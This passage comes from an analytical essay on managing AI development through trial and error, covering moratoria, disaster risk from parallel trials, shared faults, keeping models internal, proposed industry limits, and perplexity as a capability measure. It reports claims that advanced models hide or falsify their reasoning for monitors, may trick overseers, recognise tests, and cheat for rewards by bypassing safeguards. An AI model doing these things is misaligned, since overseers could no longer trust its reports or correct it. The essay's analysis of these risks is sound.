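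Customers choose among models mostly by what a model does for them, and people harmed by someone else's use of a model have no say in that choice. Customer choice also doesn't remove unpopular models, since they can remain on sale and copies of downloadable weights can circulate indefinitely.

A government could take on part of the manager's role. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that agencies impose moratoria on risky new technologies while they organize experiments to learn about the dangers and how to reduce them. The moratorium protects the public and gives the agency time to act before a new industry becomes powerful enough to resist. The article applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. With AI, an agency would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and it could not bind developers abroad. It would also depend on tests that models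 may recognize as tests.

Even a well-informed manager could not make parallel trials safe if a single trial can cause a disaster. If five independent trials each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 percent. Keeping the best model would not undo an epidemic or a power grid collapse that one of the others had caused.

The size of the possible loss determines whether a second trial is worthwhile. Suppose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a disaster in any trial wipes out the payoff from all of them. Leaving aside the cost of the trials, one trial is worth 98 on average and two are worth about 107, so the second is worthwhile. If a disaster also causes additional losses, one trial is better than two once those losses exceed about 450, or four and a half times the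 average payoff. Much larger losses would make even one trial a mistake.

Shared faults change the risk in a less obvious way. The table assumes five developers, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster.

| Source of the risk | At least one disaster | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half from a fault they share, half from separate ones | 5.9% | 1% |
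| One fault that they all share | 2% | 2% |

If the developers' models share the same faults, a disaster somewhere is less likely than if their faults differ, but no safe alternative is left when one happens. Shared faults are therefore a disadvantage if society can recover from one failure and switch to another model. If the first failure would be irreversible, the alternatives have no value, and adding different approaches only adds ways to fail.

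Croy recommends trying a diverse set of approaches where people know very little, including some that are easy to correct. This is sensible as long as the trials are safely contained. For instance, developers could use small models to compare several ways of building a model that people can reliably shut down, before anyone trains a large one. Morone and Woodhouse also recommend simultaneous trials when feedback is slow, but for severe hazards they want protection in place first.

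### The dispute over unreleased models

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates who spoke to Mills. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources are anonymous and "many" is not quantified, the article is better evidence that a serious dispute exists than of how many employees hold each view.

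Part of the concern is that feedback will fail. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. If so, a developer could watch a trial closely and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

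One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies that build them and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the models away from most malicious users and make them easier to withdraw. But fewer people would be able to notice problems, and most of those people would work for the company. The company could also use one hidden model to develop the next, so outsiders would face the effects of several generations of models without any earlier experience of them.

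Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and noted that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, since the Hugging Face hack involved unreleased models, but this doesn't mean that releasing such a model would be safer. If a model can cause a disaster during internal use, the relevant decisions are whether to train it and what it can access while it runs.

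On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry, because a developer that holds back alone may fall behind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

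Such limits could help meet several of the conditions for safe trial and error. They would keep the steps between models smaller, so lessons from one model would be more likely to apply to the next, and they would give slow harms more time to appear. They would also make it easier for any one company to stop. These benefits depend on every major developer taking part and on someone being able to check that they comply.

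Trial and error also depends on measuring a model's ability well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example by learning to use new tools.

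Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a related objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives rewards for successful ones. Mills considers this method a source of danger because more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore slow one kind of progress while encouraging the kind that makes trials harder to control.
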